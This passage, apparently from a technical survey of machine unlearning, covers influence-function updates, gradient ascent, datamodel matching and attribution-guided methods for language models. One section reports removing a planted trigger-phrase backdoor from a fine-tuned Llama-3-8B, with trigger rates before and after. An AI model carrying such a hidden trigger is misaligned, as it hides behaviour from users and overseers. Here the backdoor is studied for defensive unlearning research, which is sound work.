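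$$J(\theta)-\varepsilon\sum_{z\in S_F}L(z,\theta).$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ this is ordinary training, and at $\varepsilon=1/n$ the forget set has dropped out completely. Write $\theta(\varepsilon)$ for the parameters at the minimum. The gradient there is zero, which means

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon))=\varepsilon\sum_{z\in S_F}\nabla L(z,\theta(\varepsilon)).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$ gives $H\,\theta'(0)=\sum_{z\in S_F}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ at $\hat\theta$, and $\theta'(0)$ is the rate at which the parameters begin to move. If they kept moving at that rate until $\varepsilon$ reached $1/n$, they would arrive at

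$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta+\frac1n\,H^{-1}\sum_{z\in S_F}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The summed gradients point in the direction that increases the loss on the forget set fastest. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ lengthens the step in directions where the training loss is nearly flat and shortens it where the loss curves sharply.

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$ and its training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. With the squared loss $(\theta-x)^2$, the best value is the mean, 4. Retraining without the 10 would give 2. At $\theta=4$ the gradient of the loss on the 10 is $2(4-10)=-12$, and $H$ is 2, so the update gives

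$$4+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12\cdot(-12)=2.5.$$

The update covers only three quarters of the distance because $H$ still includes the curvature contributed by the 10. The three retained numbers contribute $\frac34\cdot 2=1.5$. Using 1.5 in place of 2 gives $4+\frac14\cdot\frac1{1.5}\cdot(-12)=2$, the correct value. This corrected update is the one-step Newton approximation. It is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, because the curvature is the same everywhere.

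Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, turned the Newton version into a removal method for linear models with convex (bowl-shaped) losses. For logistic regression the step leaves a small error, and they prove an upper bound on it that shrinks as the training set grows. Even a small error could reveal that a removed example had been in the data, so they add a random term to the training loss to hide the error. In the worst case the error grows in proportion to the number of successive removals, so a developer would eventually have to retrain.

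### Large sets, non-convex losses and approximate curvature

The shortfall in the example grows with the size of the forget set. Removing both 3 and 10 should move the estimate from 4 to 1.5, but the influence update moves it only to 2.75, half the way. Removing 2, 3 and 10 should move it to 1, but the update moves it only to 3.25, a quarter of the way. Even a few hundred documents out of billions can cause a large shortfall if they supply much of the curvature in the relevant directions, as repeated statements of a fact do.

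Newton steps reduce the problem but do not always remove it. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) worked out how the errors of both methods grow for logistic regression on random data. With $n$ examples, $d$ parameters and $k$ examples removed at random, the Newton error grows roughly as $kd/n^2$. When $d$ is larger than $k$, the influence error grows roughly as $k^{1/2}d^{3/2}/n^2$, about $\sqrt{d/k}$ times the Newton error.

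Their proof requires $n$ to be much larger than $d^2$. They expect similar behaviour outside that range, but large language models are far outside it, often with more parameters than training documents. Even for simpler models, *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) concludes that a single Newton step is not accurate enough when there are many parameters.

A neural network's loss also has many low points instead of the single one the derivation assumes, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that $H$ can then have zero or negative curvature in some directions, which leaves the formula undefined. The usual remedy is to replace $H$ with a related matrix that has no negative curvature and to add a constant $\lambda$, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. Damping also shortens the step. In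 the worked example with $\lambda=2$, removing the 10 would move the estimate from 4 to only 3.25.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence estimates for neural networks with actual retraining and split the disagreement into five parts. Three of them accounted for most of it:

- The estimate describes a small move from the trained parameters, whereas retraining starts from new random ones.
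- Damping keeps the parameters close to where they were.
- Training had not finished, so some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer.

The other two, the straight-line extrapolation and the approximate matrix calculations, were at least ten times smaller for most of the networks.

Bae and colleagues also found that the estimates instead closely match the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions close to their original values. They consider this quantity good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. It is less suitable for unlearning, because the standard there is a model that never trained on the forget set.

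Approximating the curvature also introduces error. An approximation such as EK-FAC can be accurate enough for ranking documents but not for computing an update. If it halves every score, the ranking stays the same, but the update moves the parameters only half as far as it should.

### Gradient ascent and its missing targets

Gradient ascent doesn't require curvature. It reverses ordinary training by repeatedly moving the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set. In the worked example, ascent on the 10 with a step size of 0.1 moves the estimate from 4 to 2.8, then to 1.36, then to −0.37, and so on without limit. The retrained value, 2, lies between the estimates after the first and second steps. The loss on the 10 is 64 at that value, but there is no way to tell from the loss alone that ascent should stop there.

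Unlearning should raise the loss on a forgotten example only to the level it would have in a model retrained without the forgotten data, but the developer does not know that level. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem. The developer also cannot safely assume that the loss should rise, because for a widely reported fact, such as when the Space Needle was built, the target would be almost the same as the current loss.

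Many methods add ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage. In the worked example, that training would be enough alone, because 1, 2 and 3 have only one best estimate. But if a neural network already fits the retain set, more training on it usually changes the outputs on the forget set little, so developers combine it with updates on the forget set. Georgiev and colleagues tracked individual images while running SCRUB, a popular method that does this. The model's outputs reached their targets at different times for different images, and many then overshot, so no single stopping time suited all the images.

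Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) prove in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that a model retrained without a randomly drawn forget set is likely to be about as accurate on that set as on new test data, because it has seen neither. For 1,000 forgotten examples, the chance that the two accuracies differ by five points or more is at most 1.4 percent. Lowering accuracy on the forget set far below test accuracy therefore moves the model away from the retrained one.

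They also construct a small example that resembles a repeated fact. A classifier has four training examples at the same position, and someone asks to remove two of them. Retraining without those two would keep the other two. Gradient ascent on the forgotten pair cancels descent on the remaining pair, so the model behaves as if all four had been removed. The retrained classifier gets 11 of the 12 remaining examples right, while the one trained with ascent settles on a different boundary and gets 10. A developer who wanted to remove the knowledge, not just the two examples, might welcome the cancellation, but it removes more than the formal definition requires.

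In their experiments with image classifiers, most runs of gradient ascent either barely changed the model or ruined it. Some runs seemed to unlearn ten random pictures, but identifying those runs would require knowing the right learning rate and stopping time in advance, or comparing every run with retrained models.

Language models show the same overshooting. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to small open models and then tried to unlearn some of them. They also trained reference models without the facts to be forgotten. Gradient ascent and a related method raised the loss on the forgotten facts far above its level in the reference models. At equal levels of forgetting, methods that steered the model back towards its earlier state ended up about twice as close to the reference models.

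### Matching the outputs of a retrained model

Georgiev and colleagues begin with a thought experiment. Suppose the developer could see a retrained model's outputs on some examples but could not copy its parameters. The developer could then fine-tune the original model to give the same outputs. They call this oracle matching, and it works as follows:

1. Take the whole forget set and a random sample of the retain set.
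2. For each example $x$, compare the model's output $f_x(\theta)$ with the retrained model's output $f_x^{\text{oracle}}$.
3. Change the parameters to reduce the squared difference, $\big(f_x(\theta)-f_x^{\text{oracle}}\big)^2$.
4. Repeat with a new sample from the retain set.

The outputs here are logits, the scores a classifier gives each class before converting them to probabilities. Every example now has a target. In the worked example, the loss would be $(\theta-2)^2$, and training would stop changing $\theta$ once it reached 2.

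Of course, a developer who had the retrained model would not need to unlearn anything. Datamodel matching replaces the real outputs with predicted ones:

1. Fit a datamodel for each example $x$ to be used in fine-tuning, with a weight $\beta_i(x)$ for each training document $i$.
2. When a removal request arrives, take the current model's output and subtract the weights of the forgotten documents:

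$$h(x)=f_x(\hat\theta)-\sum_{z_i\in S_F}\beta_i(x).$$

3. Fine-tune the model towards $h(x)$, exactly as in oracle matching.

A developer could also use the formula in step 2 to correct each output without changing the model. Georgiev and colleagues test this method, which they call DM-Direct. But every new input would need its own datamodel, and the model's parameters would still hold the data meant to be forgotten. Fine-tuning instead produces an ordinary model that the developer can share.

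### KLoM, a measure of the match

To measure success, Georgiev and colleagues introduced KLoM, short for KL divergence of margins. The margin is a number for how strongly a classifier favours the correct class. For each forget set they trained 100 models without it, and they unlearned it from another 100 models trained on everything. For a given picture they sorted the margins from each group into 20 bins. If a share $p_b$ of the retrained models and a share $q_b$ of the unlearned models fall into bin $b$, then

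$$\text{KLoM}(x)=\sum_b p_b\ln\frac{p_b}{q_b}.$$

A score of zero means the two groups have the same distribution. If the retrained models split 60 to 40 between two bins and the unlearned ones split 50 to 50, the score is 0.02. If the two groups never share a bin, the score is about 11.5, because the method gives empty bins a share of 0.00001 to avoid dividing by zero. Georgiev and colleagues calculated a score for every picture in the forget set, the retain set and a validation set. They reported the 95th percentile for each set so that failures on a few pictures would show up.

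An older test, U-LiRA, measures whether an observer can tell unlearned examples from examples the model never saw. A method can pass it by ruining the model, since a ruined model's outputs are alike on both kinds of example. Georgiev and colleagues got a nearly perfect U-LiRA result with gradient ascent by letting validation accuracy fall by 20 percent. KLoM penalises this because it compares the unlearned models with retrained ones, which are still accurate.

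KLoM takes a lot of compute, however. The shortened OLMo 2 1B run takes 120 GPU-days, so retraining 100 models would take 12,000. Even for image classifiers, *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) reduced the number of models in each group to ten.

### Why matching can be faster than retraining on the retain set

Georgiev and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for oracle matching in ridge regression, a linear model trained with squared loss plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared size of the parameters. They assume there are more parameters than examples. The loss has a single minimum, so ordinary gradient descent on the retain set must eventually reach the retrained parameters $\theta_*$, and only its speed is in question.

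Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are all the training inputs, $X_R$ the same for the retain set, and $\eta$ the step size. After $t$ steps, the remaining distance to $\theta_*$ is

$$\theta_t-\theta_*=\begin{cases}(1-2\eta\lambda)^t\left(I-\dfrac{2\eta}{1-2\eta\lambda}X_R^\top X_R\right)^t(\hat\theta-\theta_*) & \text{gradient descent,}\\[2ex]\left(I-2\eta X^\top X\right)^t(\hat\theta-\theta_*) & \text{oracle matching.}\end{cases}$$

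$X_R^\top X_R$ is zero in any direction that the retained inputs do not cover, so gradient descent makes progress there only through the penalty, which multiplies the remaining distance by $1-2\eta\lambda$ at each step. If $2\eta\lambda$ were 0.01, more than a third of the distance would remain after 100 steps. Oracle matching can move much faster in these directions because the forgotten inputs extend into them.

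In a simulation with 100 examples, 400 parameters and five forgotten examples, less than 0.01 percent of the required change lay in directions covered by the retain set. Oracle matching reached the target much faster than gradient descent, but it made almost no progress when it used only retained examples. Combining gradient descent with gradient ascent moved the model quickly towards the target and then past it.

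When each step used all the data, raising the penalty strength $\lambda$ from 4 to 400 made gradient descent slightly faster than oracle matching. With small random batches, as in real training, oracle matching was faster at both values of $\lambda$. The retrained parameters $\theta_*$ fit every matching target perfectly, so no batch pulls the model away from them. With ordinary losses, each batch pulls in a slightly different direction even at $\theta_*$. This argument covers only linear models and true oracle outputs, so it does not establish that predicted outputs will work for a neural network.

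### Results on two image collections

Georgiev and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and on Living-17, a set of animal pictures from ImageNet. They used nine forget sets for CIFAR-10 and three for Living-17. Some sets were random picks, and others contained similar pictures, such as dogs facing the same way.

Oracle matching came close to the retrained models on all three groups of pictures while using less than 5 percent of the compute for full retraining. A new model had to complete more than 60 percent of a full training run to match the retrained models as well on the forget set. A sample of about 4 percent of the training data was enough to keep the model close to its targets on most of the retain set.

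Datamodel matching did nearly as well as oracle matching and clearly better than gradient ascent, gradient descent and SCRUB. The older methods often left the model further from the retrained models, as measured by KLoM, than doing nothing would have. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five of the forget sets, with each method at the settings that gave its best match on the forget set.

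| Forget set | Gradient ascent | SCRUB | Datamodel matching | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random pictures | 88.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 88.5 |
| 100 similar pictures, first group | 88.1 | 82.0 | 89.9 | 88.5 |
| 100 similar pictures, second group | 88.3 | 81.6 | 89.9 | 88.4 |
| 500 pictures, from two contrasting groups | 84.2 | 85.7 | 89.5 | 88.4 |
| 500 pictures, from two other contrasting groups | 10.9 | 85.4 | 89.9 | 88.5 |

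In the last row, gradient ascent reduced the classifier's accuracy almost to chance. Across all nine forget sets, datamodel matching produced models that were 0.9 to 1.5 points more accurate than the retrained ones. A perfect match would have had the same accuracy, so this difference is an error in the match.

The match was also imperfect for a minority of retained and validation images, and it was worst for the retained ones. Georgiev and colleagues suspect this is because fine-tuning undoes some of the original model's overfitting to those images.

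The effects of examples on each other mattered when the forgotten pictures were similar. In one test, the researchers kept only each picture's effect on the model's output for that same picture. This made no difference for random forget sets but made predictions noticeably worse for similar ones. Documents that state the same fact are much more like a set of similar pictures than a random set.

### The cost of the datamodels

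The 5 percent figure excludes the compute used to fit the datamodels. Georgiev and colleagues fitted them to 20,000 classifiers, each trained on half of the pictures, which is equivalent to about 10,000 full training runs. They treat this as a one-time computation spread over many removal requests, as is common in unlearning research. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues object that the method scales less well when all the compute is counted.

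If each removal takes 5 percent of the compute of retraining, the developer saves 95 percent of a training run per removal. After about 10,500 removals, the compute saved would equal the compute used to build the datamodels. Georgiev and colleagues found that 1,000 classifiers were enough for effective unlearning, which lowers the figure to about 530 removals. They also tried TRAK in place of regression, which took about a thousandth of the original compute and would lower the figure to about 11. The unlearned models matched retrained ones less closely with TRAK than with regression, but still more closely than with the older methods.

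For a language model, 1,000 half-length versions of the shortened OLMo 2 1B run would take 60,000 GPU-days and cost over $4 million at $3 per GPU-hour. Each output also needs its own datamodel, and a language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens at every position, compared with ten classes in CIFAR-10. Georgiev and colleagues say that extending the method directly to language modelling would be too expensive without additional techniques, and leave it for future work.

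### Evidence from language models

No one appears to have published a test of the full method on a language model. Methods designed for language models, such as *GUARD* (2025) and the one in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), use attribution in other ways.

Compute might not be the only obstacle, because a datamodel's predictions could be wrong for a fact that several documents repeat. In the invented example of twenty documents, the datamodel weights add up to 0.27. Subtracting them from a recall of 0.999 gives a target of about 0.73, although a model retrained without the documents would not recall the fact at all. Fitting the datamodel to log-odds, which level off less than probabilities do, would lower the target only to about 0.4. A model fine-tuned to match either target perfectly could still recall the fact much of the time. The image experiments do not rule this out,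 since none of the forget sets was chosen to contain every picture of its kind.

The closest language-model experiment used real oracle outputs, so it tests the matching step without the datamodels. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model, the oracle, on the English alone, then fine-tuned the first to match its outputs on text in both languages. The difference in outputs fell almost to zero.

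Lee and colleagues then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The matched model relearned it much faster than the model that had never seen it, so its parameters must have kept something useful for Korean that did not show in its outputs. The same happened when they removed multiplication and division from a model trained on arithmetic. KLoM would miss such knowledge because it compares only outputs.

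A match with the reference may also fail to carry over to new wordings. Yang and Yeung found that some unlearned models matched the reference well on the wordings used in training, but their average loss on paraphrases of the forgotten facts was 2.82 lower than if they had never learned the facts.

Lee and colleagues prevented the fast relearning by training a new model, starting from random parameters, to match the same outputs. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the model trained only on English, but this method requires training a model from scratch. As a compromise, they added noise to the unlearned model's parameters before repairing it. In small-scale tests, this resisted relearning as well as full retraining did, but at its strongest setting it still used 60 to 80 percent of the compute of full retraining.

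## Unlearning language models with the help of attribution

Datamodel matching takes too much compute for language models, so researchers have looked for less demanding uses of attribution. Most of these approaches start with an ordinary unlearning method and a given forget set, then use attribution to decide how strongly to unlearn each example, or each token within it.

The usual test is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning. It has 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, 20 for each. An experimenter fine-tunes a model on all of them and then tries to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors. The model's pretraining data cannot include these authors, and fine-tuning a reference model on only the remaining authors takes little compute. The benchmark also supplies the complete set of examples to forget, so the test does not require fact tracing.

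Many TOFU results use ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduces in order. A model that never trained on the forgotten authors still scores about 38 out of 100 on questions about them, because it repeats words from the question and invents a plausible answer. A score near zero therefore means the model has forgotten too much.

The table summarises four attribution-based methods.

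| Method | What it scores | What the score changes | How the targeted material entered the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GUARD* | Each forgotten example's effect on retained data | The example's weight in the unlearning loss | Fine-tuning |
| RapidUn | Influence among forgotten and retained examples | Weights for both kinds of example | Fine-tuning |
| DareU | How much an answer resembles the forgotten data | The reward for producing the answer | Fine-tuning |
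| TokenUnlearn | How much each token depends on the question's nouns | Which tokens the model unlearns | Fine-tuning, and pretraining in one test |

### Weighting examples by their influence

Gradient ascent on a forgotten example can also raise the loss on retained data. To a first approximation, the damage is proportional to the product of the example's gradient $g_i$ and the average gradient over the retain set, $\bar g_r$. *GUARD* uses this product as a score and turns it into a weight:

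$$a_i=\bar g_r^{\top}g_i,\qquad \omega_i=n_f\,\frac{e^{-a_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-a_j/\tau}}.$$

Here $n_f$ is the number of forgotten examples, and $\tau$ controls how much the weights vary around their average of 1. If two examples score 0 and 0.03 and $\tau$ is 0.03, their weights are 1.46 and 0.54. The unlearning loss multiplies each example's contribution by its weight, so the example that would do more damage counts less.

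The researchers combined these weights with several methods, including negative preference optimization (NPO). NPO is a form of gradient ascent that makes smaller updates on an example as the model becomes less likely to produce it. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for Llama-2-7B after unlearning 10 percent of TOFU.

| Method | Retained authors | Forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.6 | 98.5 |
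| Gradient ascent | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Gradient ascent with GUARD | 22.4 | 2.1 |
| NPO | 78.5 | 35.2 |
| NPO with GUARD | 89.3 | 33.8 |

A model that scores 22.4 on retained authors is still badly damaged, although the paper describes this first improvement as a 124-fold increase. The result with NPO is more useful because it recovers about half of the loss on retained authors with slightly more forgetting. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers computed the scores from only a fifth of the retain set (87.2 on retained authors), or from questions GPT-4 had written about fictional authors (86.1).

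The gradients seem to matter. For every 100 points lost on the forgotten authors, NPO with GUARD lost 14 on the retained ones, while NPO with weights based on the similarity of text embeddings lost 27.

The paper's analysis also suggests that GUARD might help less with repeated statements of one fact than with a mixed set of questions about invented authors. The expected benefit is proportional to the variance of the scores $a_i$, and if every forgotten example has the same score, all the weights equal 1 and the weighting has no effect. Twenty statements of one fact probably have similar gradients, so their scores would probably vary little.

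On a second benchmark, MUSE, the researchers unlearned BBC news articles from a model fine-tuned on them. GUARD raised NPO's score for retained knowledge from 37.2 to 50.0, compared with 55.2 before unlearning. But the score for knowledge of the unlearned articles was still 45.2, down from 63.9. A test for traces of these articles gave 98.2, far outside the acceptable range of −5 to 5.

*RapidUn* (Zhao, Lin and Zhao, 2025) weights the retained examples too. It estimates how much each example in the forget and retain sets influences every other example in either set. A forgotten example gets a high weight if it strongly influences the other forgotten examples and has little effect on the retained ones. A retained example gets a high weight if it supports the other retained examples without supporting the forgotten ones. The weights stay fixed while the model is trained to lower the loss on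 the retain set and raise it on the forget set. This training changes only LoRA adapters, a small set of parameters added to the model.

The main test of RapidUn was removing a planted behaviour rather than a fact. Llama-3-8B was fine-tuned on about 8,000 instructions, of which 799 contained a trigger phrase and had an irrelevant science-fiction reply. The forget set held only about 40 of the 799. Before unlearning, the triggers worked 84 percent of the time. RapidUn lowered this to 15 percent, compared with 25 percent for equal weights and 5 percent for retraining on the clean data. Leaving out the influence between the sets gave 16 percent, so most of the improvement came from influence within each set.

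This is encouraging for document tracing, because an incomplete list was enough to suppress most of the behaviour. Even with ten examples, the rate fell to 24 percent. Retraining without those ten would presumably have changed little, since nearly 790 others would have remained. However, the planted examples all teach much the same response, so they resemble an answer pattern more than a collection of facts.

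In a larger test, RapidUn took 8 minutes, compared with 10 hours for retraining, but lowered the trigger rate by 29 points, compared with 97 for retraining. On TOFU, RapidUn's scores for forgetting and general usefulness were only 0.01 higher than those of the best competing method. Zhao and colleagues state that their experiments do not show that RapidUn removes hazardous knowledge or is equivalent to retraining.

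### Training the model to lose its resemblance to the data

Gradient ascent lacks a target for unlearning, so *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* proposes one that is the same for every example, an attribution score of zero. If the model has forgotten someone's data, an attribution method should give those data that score for any answer the model produces.

The method, DareU, groups the training data by owner and trains a small language model to classify whose data a text resembles. The attribution score is the probability this classifier assigns to the owner who requested removal. DareU then trains the original language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and those with higher rewards become more likely. The reward is close to zero for a low attribution score and falls to −1 for a high one. A second term keeps the model's outputs on retained data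 close to what they were before unlearning.

One question is which of an invented author's books shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. The original model gives the right title and gets an attribution score of 0.9998. A retrained model makes up a title, *The X-Ray of Shadows*, and gets 0.006. A ruined model that only repeats the word "keen" gets 0.28. The ruined model would rank best under the gradient ascent objective because it gives the right answer the lowest probability, whereas the retrained model ranks best by attribution score.

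This advantage does not hold in general. Across the forget set, a model that collapsed under gradient ascent had an average attribution score of 0.013, lower than DareU's 0.324. Lowering the score is therefore not enough to prevent collapse, and DareU probably depends heavily on the terms that limit how much the model's outputs can change.

On TOFU, Llama-2-7B had a ROUGE-L score of 41 on forgotten authors after unlearning with DareU, close to the retrained model's 38. Its score on retained authors fell from 90 to 80, while the retrained model scored 92. On a collection of paper abstracts, DareU was much further from retraining, with a score of 46 on the forgotten abstracts compared with 17. On TOFU, DareU took 39 percent as long as retraining, a modest time saving.

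DareU's classifier learns what each owner's text looks like but does not measure how that text affected the model, so it is closer to BM25 than to an influence score. If several owners' documents state the same fact, even a perfectly retrained model could give an answer that the classifier assigns to the wrong owner.

### Choosing tokens within a document

In fact tracing, it helped to score a document by only its highest-scoring tokens. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, apply a similar idea to the unlearning update. Their method, TokenUnlearn, compares the model's probability for each answer token before and after masking the nouns in the question:

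$$\Delta_i=\big|\log p(\text{token}_i\mid\text{question})-\log p(\text{token}_i\mid\text{masked question})\big|.$$

A large difference suggests that the token depends on the particular person or thing in the question. The final score weights this difference at 0.7 and the model's uncertainty about the token at 0.3. In the main version, the unlearning loss includes only the top 20 percent of tokens. Varying the weight on uncertainty between 0.1 and 0.6 had little effect on how well the model retained other answers.

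On TOFU, they measured extraction strength, which is higher when the model needs to see less of an answer to complete it exactly. With NPO on Llama-2-7B, selecting tokens lowered extraction strength on forgotten answers from 0.21 to 0.08 and raised it on retained answers from 0.47 to 0.66. The same selection improved both figures for three other unlearning methods.

Wu and Zhou also used WMDP to test hazardous knowledge in released models. They did not add this knowledge first, so the models must have learned it in their original training. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-8B. Guessing would score about 25 percent.

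| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 75.9 | 54.3 | 66.3 |
| NPO | 42.6 | 28.0 | 57.1 |
| NPO on selected tokens | 40.8 | 25.4 | 61.6 |

Token selection mainly reduced the damage to general knowledge. Accuracy on the biology questions was still well above chance. Wu and Zhou did not test whether further training brings the knowledge back.

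None of the four methods searches for the documents that taught the model a fact. GUARD and RapidUn score examples that are already in the forget set or retain set, DareU scores the model's answers, and TokenUnlearn scores tokens in text that the experimenter supplies. In the WMDP test, the forget set was a corpus supplied with the benchmark. To make a model unlearn a single fact from pretraining, a developer would first have to find or write suitable documents.

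### Using unlearning to check attribution

We can also use unlearning to test attribution without retraining. If attribution correctly identifies data that support an ability, unlearning those data should damage the ability more than unlearning other data.

Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, proposed an early version called UnTrac. It applies gradient ascent to one training data set at a time and measures how much the loss rises on a test set. They pretrained a 125-million-parameter model on eight data sets, then retrained it with each one left out in turn to find each data set's true effect. The test sets measured how readily the model produces toxic language, biased sentences and false answers.

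With equal amounts of data from each source, the correlations between UnTrac's estimates and the true effects were 0.42, 0.74 and 0.31. For a standard influence function, the correlations were −0.07, 0.56 and 0.25. Isonuma and Titov point out that gradient-based scores approximate a single step of unlearning, and in their experiments one step was usually not enough. UnTrac's estimates are rough, and they concern whole data sets such as Wikipedia, not documents about one fact.

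UnTrac needs a separate unlearning run for each training set. A faster version unlearns the test set once and measures how much the loss rises on each training set. For a single small step, both depend on the same product of gradients, so they should roughly agree. The faster version scored 0.37, 0.81 and 0.58. Berdoz and colleagues later used a similar reversal to rank individual passages.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, applied the idea to the pretraining corpus of OLMo 3 7B. They sorted documents into 576 regions by crossing 24 topics with 24 formats, and sampled 5.68 million documents. They used TrackStar to estimate each document's influence on four benchmarks and averaged the scores within each region. They considered the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret.

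Social reasoning, tested with the SocialIQA benchmark, drew on different regions from the other three abilities. The influence patterns of those three had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another, but at most 0.22 with the pattern for social reasoning. The region that supported social reasoning most strongly was customer-support text about literature.

To test these scores, the researchers unlearned high-influence regions and compared the damage with that from unlearning random material on the same topics. They made 72 comparisons for each benchmark.

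| Benchmark | Extra loss of accuracy from unlearning high-influence regions (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge, science reasoning | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Only the SocialIQA result clearly supports the attribution scores, and the ARC-Challenge result points against them. Choosing the random material from the same topics is a strong control because it separates the effect of the scores from that of the subject matter. A weak result may mean that the scores are wrong, but it may also mean that the unlearning failed to reverse the effect of the documents or that other regions support the same ability.

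The study therefore provides some evidence that attribution can find useful regions of a pretraining corpus. It does not show that attribution can find the documents behind a single fact, because averaging over thousands of documents removes the detail that fact tracing needs.

### Subtracting an update from an earlier checkpoint

All the methods so far work from the finished model, which has already learned the targeted material. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, instead use a checkpoint saved before the model saw it. Their method is called model state arithmetic (MSA):

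1. Fine-tune the earlier checkpoint $\theta_0$ on the forget set to get $\theta_1$.
2. Optionally, fine-tune the same checkpoint on a sample of retained data to get $\theta_2$.
3. Subtract the first change from the finished model and add the second:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta-\alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0)+\beta(\theta_2-\theta_0).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of each correction. The compute required depends on the size of the forget set, not the length of the original training run. The developer has to keep only the earlier weights, the documents to be forgotten, and some retained data for the second step.

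For TOFU, Rezaei and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify each answer as closest to the true answer, a wrong answer or the retrained reference model's answer. The table gives results for OLMo 2 7B after unlearning 10 percent of the authors. The RMU method pushes the model's internal activations on forgotten text towards random values.

| Method | True answer forgotten | Answer closest to the reference model's | Retained answer preserved |
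|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 19% | 14% | 94% |
| NPO | 71% | 30% | 76% |
| RMU | 92% | 8% | 94% |
| Same subtraction, using the finished model | 53% | 26% | 82% |
| MSA, checkpoint just before TOFU | 84% | 42% | 82% |
| MSA, checkpoint at 3.7 trillion tokens | 83% | 44% | 85% |
| MSA, checkpoint at 0.5 trillion tokens | 78% | 31% | 64% |

Using an earlier checkpoint clearly helped, even one from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier, though a very early one did more damage to retained answers. RMU made the model forget the most, but Rezaei and colleagues note that the model then often refuses to answer, which could reveal whose data the developer removed. MSA came closest to the reference model, but fewer than half of its answers matched.

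In another experiment, they fine-tuned a smaller model on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text. Checkpoints from before TOFU still worked well, but with a checkpoint from between the two stages, the unlearned model was easy to tell apart from the reference model. This matters for facts learned in pretraining, because a widely repeated fact may appear before the first useful checkpoint.

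### Bringing back what the model knew before

RESTOR, an earlier benchmark led by Rezaei, tests whether unlearning restores the correct answers that bad data have displaced, which suppressing the wrong answers does not do. Researchers train a model on documents containing false claims about well-known people and things, make it unlearn those documents, and ask it 1,051 questions about the same subjects. Unlearning succeeds if the model is again as accurate as one that never saw the false documents.

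| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the false documents | 64.8 | 49.8 |
| After training on them | 44.3 | 37.6 |
| NPO | 48.5 | 34.7 |
| RMU | 41.5 | 36.0 |
| Best method without an earlier checkpoint | 49.2 | 40.3 |
| MSA, checkpoint just before the false documents | 64.0 | 47.8 |
| MSA, older checkpoint | 59.4 | 45.7 |

MSA recovered most of the lost accuracy, while several other methods left the model worse than before unlearning. The results with older checkpoints are a better test of MSA than those with the most recent one, because a developer who had the most recent checkpoint could return to it instead. With the older OLMo 2 checkpoint, which had seen only about an eighth of the pretraining tokens, MSA still recovered two thirds of the lost accuracy.

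RESTOR also shows why the aim of a removal matters. A refusal is a failure when a developer is correcting false information and wants the model to return to its earlier answer, but a developer removing hazardous knowledge might prefer a refusal.

### Replaying training without the deleted documents

MSA has to estimate how the deleted documents affected the model, but exact replay does not. The developer loads the last checkpoint from before the first deleted document and repeats the rest of training without the deleted documents, keeping the original settings and document order. In 2025, Nadkarni and colleagues ran partial replays of OLMo 2's training, but they replaced the documents instead of leaving them out and stopped after a short stretch.

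| | Model state arithmetic | Exact replay |
|---|---|---|
| Model state to store | Earlier weights | Earlier weights, optimizer state and random-number state |
| Data to store | Forget set and a sample of retained data | All later training data, in order |
| Other records | None | Batch boundaries, learning rates, code and software versions |
| Compute | A short fine-tuning run | The rest of the training run |
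| Guarantee | None | The model that the same run would have produced without the deleted documents |

The stored state is larger because common optimizers keep two running averages for every parameter. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the parameters and both averages take about 84 gigabytes in 32-bit precision, compared with 14 gigabytes for 16-bit weights alone.

The guarantee also requires the computer to repeat its arithmetic exactly. This happened with Speck and Shepard's small models but not in the OLMo 2 reruns. An inexact replay still gives a valid retrained model, but an auditor could not confirm the result by repeating the run and comparing every parameter.

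Replaying training saves much less compute when many documents state the same fact. If $N$ documents state a fact and appear at random points in training, the first one appears on average after a fraction $1/(N+1)$ of the run. A replay therefore has to repeat half of the training on average if there is one document, and 95 percent if there are twenty. For OLMo 2 7B, repeating 95 percent would take about 10,500 of the roughly 11,000 GPU-days needed to start again. The replay would also train the model again on every statement of the fact that the developer had failed to find.

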